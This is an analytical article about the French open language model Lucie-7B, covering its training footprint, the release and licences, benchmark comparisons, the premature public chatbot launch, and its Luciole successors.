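| | Manufacturing (tonnes) | Lifetime (years) | Tonnes per year | Grams per GPU-hour |
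|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors and nodes | 748 | 10 | 74.8 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 541 | 9 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| Power supply equipment | 268 | 25 | 10.7 | 0.9 |
| Cooling system | 612 | 20 | 30.6 | 2.7 |
| Refrigerant leaks and diesel | – | – | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| Electricity | – | – | 223.5 | 19.6 |
| Total | | | 417.7 | 36.7 |

The electricity row is based on 10,299 megawatt-hours a year and emissions of 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, the French average for 2024. That average is low because most French electricity is nuclear, so making the equipment emits almost as much as running it. Electricity accounts for about 11.3 of Lucie's 21.1 tonnes, which is less than the 2025 figure even though the number of hours is larger. The increase between the two publications therefore comes from the wider scope.

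The result depends heavily on the assumed lifetimes. IDRIS expects to use its processors intensively for about six years and more lightly for another four. If they lasted only six years, the footprint would rise from 21.1 to about 23.6 tonnes. The figure of 164 kilograms for making one H100 comes from Nvidia and, as Léobet and colleagues acknowledge, covers only part of the process. The accounting method has an uncertainty of about 20%, which they did not apply to the total. Doing so would give a range of 17 to 25 tonnes.

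The assessment also leaves out the building, the staff, and all use of the model after training. Because it omits experiments and failed runs, the true footprint is larger by an unknown amount. Lorré works at LINAGORA and Lavallée at IDRIS, so two of the three authors assessed their own organisations' work, and no outside body carried out a formal review.

Gouvert and colleagues had compared their 12.85 tonnes with 31.22 tonnes for Llama 2 7B and 390 for Llama 3 8B. Léobet and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from such comparisons. Their own figure includes manufacturing, while Meta's figure for Llama 2 covers only the operation of older processors on American electricity. The two models also differ in their training text and in how well they perform. An even larger problem with the Llama 3 comparison is that Llama 3 was trained on about five times as many tokens as Lucie-7B. Lucie's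 lower figure mostly reflects France's low-carbon electricity and the smaller amount of training, and is not evidence that its makers trained more efficiently.

### Water and heat

Jean Zay's cooling system evaporates about 1,500 cubic metres of water a year. Léobet and colleagues attribute 5% of this, or 76 cubic metres, to Lucie-7B. This is probably about twice too high, because it applies Lucie's share of the H100 partition to the water use of the whole machine. The partition uses a little under half of Jean Zay's electricity. Dividing the water by electricity use would give Lucie, which used about 520 megawatt-hours, about 36 cubic metres.

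Power stations use much more water than the computing centre does. The assessment cites a figure of 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour from the electricity company EDF but leaves this water out of its total. Including it would add roughly 450 cubic metres for Lucie's training.

Some of the machine's heat goes into a district heating network. Gouvert and colleagues write that it heats all the buildings on the Saclay plateau, the research district south of Paris where IDRIS is located. Léobet and colleagues give a more modest figure of about 6,500 megawatt-hours a year, enough to heat about 1,500 new homes. They do not deduct the heat from the carbon footprint.

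## What was released, and how does Lucie-7B compare with similar open models?

OpenLLM-France published almost everything another team would need to study Lucie-7B or continue its training. In 2025 evaluations, the model scored close to the best models of its size on some French tests, but well behind newer models in English, mathematics and reading comprehension.

### The release

| Item | Licence | Date |
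|---|---|---|
| Base model | Apache 2.0 | Weights uploaded around December 2024 |
| Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 | Apache 2.0 | February 2025 |
| Lucie-7B-Instruct-human-data | Apache 2.0 | Last updated 19 March 2025 |
| Technical report | – | 15 March 2025 |
| Training dataset | Creative Commons | Last updated 27 May 2025 |
| Training and data-processing code | AGPL | – |

The code is on GitHub, and the models and data are on Hugging Face, where OpenLLM-France's *Lucie LLM* lists them with their dates. According to GENCI, the model is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The code is under the stricter AGPL, which requires anyone who changes the code and runs it as an online service to offer their version to the users.

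The base model takes up 13.4 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. According to OpenLLM-France, it runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, or on one with 6 gigabytes if the program stores each parameter in four bits.

The release also includes 40 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Thirty-five come from the main phase, mostly 25,000 steps apart (about 105 billion tokens at the full batch size), and five come from the context extension. OpenLLM-France also released the training logs and the optimiser's saved state, which a team needs to resume training smoothly. Researchers can use these materials to find out when a skill appeared, or to resume training from a checkpoint with different text, for instance to repeat the annealing without Flan.

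### Is it open source?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard list of open-source software licences, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under the definition, everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system. They must also have the means to modify it, namely the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

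Developers must describe all the training data, including any part they cannot share, and explain where to get the rest, but they do not have to publish it. GENCI writes that Lucie-7B complies, and this seems right because its makers described the Persée texts they withheld. Llama 3.1 does not comply, because Meta restricts its use and has not disclosed its training data in any detail. Mistral 7B has an open licence, but its training data is also secret.

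Because of Persée, Lucie-7B still falls slightly short of what OpenLLM France (2026) calls "truly open source", which requires openly licensed training data.

The European Open Source AI Index treats v1.1, the later of the two instruction-tuned versions, as the finished product. Its entry lists well-documented code, a detailed model card and a preprint, but no published paper. According to the entry, the makers did not share some of the fine-tuning data. Its link for the base model's data leads to an instruction-tuned model, apparently by mistake, but the correct link is further down under the dataset's documentation.

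### The base model's scores

Gouvert and colleagues compared Lucie-7B with six models that were often used for comparison at the time: Bloom 7B, Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and CroissantLLM, which has only 1.3 billion parameters. They used English tests, a French test collection called FrenchBench, and German, Spanish and Italian translations of the science test ARC.

Lucie-7B scored higher than Bloom and CroissantLLM throughout, with mixed results against Falcon. It was close to the strongest models in French but behind Llama 3.1 and Mistral in English, especially on MMLU, GSM8K and Winogrande (a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to). In its slides, OpenLLM-France (2025) describes the model as "state-of-the-art on French" and "OK in English", and says only that it is heading in the right direction for the other three languages.

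An outside test gives a more detailed picture. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French-English models, includes Lucie-7B among its rivals. These are some of the scores, in per cent, when each question follows five solved examples:

| | ARC, English | ARC, French | HellaSwag, English | HellaSwag, French | Belebele, French | MMLU, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie-7B | 51.0 | 47.9 | 72.1 | 65.6 | 46.8 | 40.3 |
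| Llama 2 7B | 52.0 | 42.9 | 78.2 | 58.8 | 43.8 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 50.1 | 81.0 | 67.3 | 83.6 | 65.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 59.0 | 50.7 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.6 | 71.7 | 62.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 78.4 | 69.8 | 76.1 | 57.3 |
| Gaperon-Young 8B | 55.8 | 51.2 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 72.7 | 51.9 |

The ARC columns show scores on the harder half of that test. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and in Belebele it answers questions about a passage. All four tests have four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

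The French training text clearly helps Lucie-7B on ARC and HellaSwag. Lucie-7B loses only 3 points on ARC when the questions are in French, while Llama 3.1 loses 8 and OLMo 2, a model trained mainly on English, loses 20. On HellaSwag, Lucie-7B is 10 points behind Mistral in English but level with it in French.

On Belebele, however, OLMo 2 answers questions about French passages far better than Lucie-7B does. Lucie-7B scores only 48.6% on the English version, so the difficulty has little to do with French. Some of it may come from the format. In the software that *Gaperon* used, the model's answer on ARC and HellaSwag is the option whose full text it rates most probable, whereas on Belebele and MMLU it has to produce the right letter. A base model may understand a passage and still fail to connect its answer to a letter. Lucie-7B's French Belebele score falls to 35.7% without solved examples,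 which fits this explanation. But five examples should make the format clear, so a large part of the gap is probably real.

In *Gaperon*, Lucie-7B averages 59.9% on the French tests and Llama 3.1 averages 65.7%. These averages understate the gap between the models because they include a yes-or-no test on which Llama 3.1 did unusually badly. That test has only 178 questions, according to *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025). Without it, the gap grows from 6 points to almost 14. Across all ten tests in both languages, Lucie-7B averages 61.0%, Llama 2 59.8% and Llama 3.1 72.2%. Gouvert and colleagues also found their model closer to Llama 2 than to Llama 3.

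### Why was it behind?

The amount of training text cannot fully explain Lucie-7B's lower MMLU score. Llama 3.1 had about five times as much text, but Gaperon-Young had only 3.5 trillion tokens and EuroLLM about 4 trillion, and both scored much higher than Lucie-7B. Both also divided their training between languages, so the smaller share of English cannot be the whole explanation either.

The remaining possible explanations are the kind of text Lucie-7B trained on and when it trained on it. Gouvert and colleagues blame the late introduction of mathematics and code, and OpenLLM France accepts that using only data it can openly share "may impact model performance". The data restriction is only a limited explanation, because OLMo 2 also has public training data and scored 62.8% on MMLU. Lucie's very short annealing phase probably contributed too.

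Some of the difference may also reflect training on material that resembles the tests. *Gaperon* measured this effect by deliberately training one version of an 8-billion-parameter model on benchmark test questions, which raised its MMLU score from 52% to 65%, about the level of Llama 3.1. The paper does not claim that other developers did the same. Anyone can search Lucie's published dataset for test questions, but outsiders cannot check Llama or Mistral this way.

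*Gaperon* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that was also trained on Jean Zay's H100s. Training on 4 trillion tokens took 164,000 GPU-hours, about a third of Lucie-7B's total, even though the model was larger and the training text longer. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the GPUs ran at about 33% of their nominal peak, compared with 6 or 7% for Lucie-7B. The Gaperon team used 256 GPUs instead of 512 and wrote its own training software. Since the same hardware could run much more efficiently, Lucie-7B's low efficiency more likely came from how its developers divided the work or set up their software, perhaps along with early problems on the new partition.

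### Two instruction-tuned versions

OpenLLM-France published two assistants based on Lucie-7B. The team trained Lucie-7B-Instruct-human-data on requests and answers from people, and Lucie-7B-Instruct-v1.1 mostly on synthetic data generated by other language models. Synthetic data is cheap and plentiful, but it can pass on the other models' mistakes, and some companies' terms forbid using their models' output to build a competitor.

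According to the part of the OpenLLM-France slides titled "Instruction Tuning (the start…)", instruction-tuned Lucie beat Llama 2 in mathematics and was competitive with Mistral's assistant, but fell short of Llama 3.1. It did well on French tests and less well on English ones.

The tuning also shortened the usable context. In needle-in-a-haystack tests, v1.1 could find information in texts of up to about 22,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the base model. Instruction data usually consists of short exchanges, and a model trained only on these can lose some of its ability to handle long texts.

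Beauchemin and colleagues tested all three Lucie models on 23 French tasks without giving them solved examples. The tasks included judging grammar, classifying film reviews and matching Quebec expressions to their definitions. The base model averaged 37.8%, compared with 33.1% for the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The human-data version averaged 35.4%, and v1.1 averaged 29.2%, below the 31.2% for random answers.

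These averages are poor evidence of how well a model understands French. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant also scored below chance, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Some tasks require the model to copy an answer exactly from a text, and even leading commercial models often scored zero on them because they rephrased the answer. The low score for v1.1 may therefore reflect the form of its answers more than their content.

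### The public chatbot

LINAGORA opened a chatbot at lucie.chat on 23 January 2025. Le Bonbon's *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025) describes the launch as the start of a one-month trial. The company closed the site on 25 January, after users spread the chatbot's wrong answers across social media.

Guy (2025), in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*, collected several of the chatbot's wrong answers for CNN. Asked to multiply 5 by (3+2), it gave 17, the result of ignoring the brackets. It gave the square root of a goat as one and recommended cow's eggs as "a healthy and nutritious food". Sugy (2025), in *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul* for Le Figaro, adds that it gave the weight of the holes in a Gruyère cheese as 10 to 20 grams and would talk like Adolf Hitler on request.

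The publicity made matters worse. An education ministry account had announced on X that Lucie would be adapted for education during 2025, so people imagined it in classrooms within months, but the ministry was not yet a partner in the project. LINAGORA had also promoted Lucie as a national symbol, with a logo of a woman in a blue, white and red shawl. The member of parliament Alexandre Sabatou used the affair in a written question, *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, to complain that ideology was displacing scientific rationality in AI. Another question in the Assemblée nationale was about the use of public money.

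In its statement that Saturday, LINAGORA called Lucie an academic research project and admitted that the launch was premature. It knew the instruction tuning was only partial but wrongly thought it could open the site anyway, partly to collect more instruction data from users. It also regretted not warning people about the model's weak reasoning. Sugy reports another excuse, that Lucie had access only to French open-source data, which cannot be right because a third of the training text was English.

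None of these reports identifies the model behind the chatbot. It was probably an instruction-tuned version earlier than v1.1, which the European index dates to February. Most of the mocked answers point to the missing tuning. A base model will continue a text about cow's eggs, and developers rely on later training to make an assistant question a false premise or refuse to play Hitler. The arithmetic errors point to the base model itself, which could solve only about a quarter of the GSM8K problems. The examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, because users shared the most ridiculous answers. Maudet told CNN that the team would update the model and test it privately before reopening the site.

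### Luciole

Lucie's successors, called Luciole (firefly), have 1, 8 and 23 billion parameters. OpenLLM-France again used the Apache 2.0 license for *Luciole-1B-Base* and published the model's own training dataset. About 30% of the pretraining text is French, as with Lucie-7B, but the team used more text overall and a much longer annealing phase.

The 8-billion-parameter model also has a different, hybrid design that includes Mamba layers. A Mamba layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and updates it with each new one, instead of storing keys and values for every token. Long texts therefore take less computing power and memory to process, and the base model's context length is 131,000 tokens.

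The instruction tuning changed even more. OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Instruct-1.1* describes three stages. The model first trained on 2.6 million examples that include written-out reasoning, then on 2.1 million without it, going through each set four times. The last stage, direct preference optimisation, used 284,000 examples, each containing a request with a better and a worse answer. This training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

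Nearly all of this data was in English, but OpenLLM-France reports that the model follows French instructions better than most other open multilingual models, and attributes this to the French text in its pretraining. The *Gaperon* experiments support this explanation. Across several mixtures of English and French instruction data, adding more French improved French results only modestly and lowered English scores. The Luciole assistant again lost context length because it was trained on sequences of at most 16,384 tokens. Its instruction data was still unpublished when the model came out.

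The most useful comparison of Lucie and Luciole is *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which tests knowledge about France. The French versions of ARC and HellaSwag are machine translations from English, so they contain translation errors and nothing about French life. A model could do well on them despite having learned little about the history, politics and cooking that Lorré wanted Lucie to cover. *CARTE* has 3,132 new questions about the thirteen regions of mainland France and Corsica, and Gemini 3 Flash generated them from French documents. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the original questions, and another language model screened the rest. Each question has five options, including "I don't know", which counts as wrong.

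| Assistant | Parameters (billion) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Luciole-23B | 23.2 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 72.8% |
| Luciole-8B | 8.1 | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 67.7% |
| Gaperon 8B | 8.0 | 64.6% |
| Lucie-7B v1.1 | 6.7 | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 7.2 | 54.7% |
| Luciole-1B | 1.3 | 44.9% |
| CroissantLLM | 1.3 | 20.6% |

Lucie-7B's result is disappointing for a model trained on so much French. It scored 12 points below Llama 3.1, for which French was a minor language. This test also requires models to answer with a letter, which may have lowered Lucie's score, and it did not include Lucie's base model. Even so, a large share of French text in training did not guarantee better knowledge of France.

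Luciole-8B scored 15 points higher than Lucie-7B, and most of the improvement must come from its training and new design rather than its extra parameters. Across the 32 open-weight models in the test, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 28 points, so going from 6.7 to 8.1 billion parameters would add only about 2. Luciole-23B had the best score of the 32, though it was also the second largest. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model, scored 95%. The OpenLLM France project supported Almeida Carneiro and colleagues' work, so the test is not fully independent of Luciole's makers.

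LINAGORA has since trained a series of small models, each with a billion parameters, to measure the effect of different proportions of English and French. Featherless' *luciole-ablation-1B-en0.5-fr0.5* describes one that was trained on 100 billion tokens of text, half in each language.
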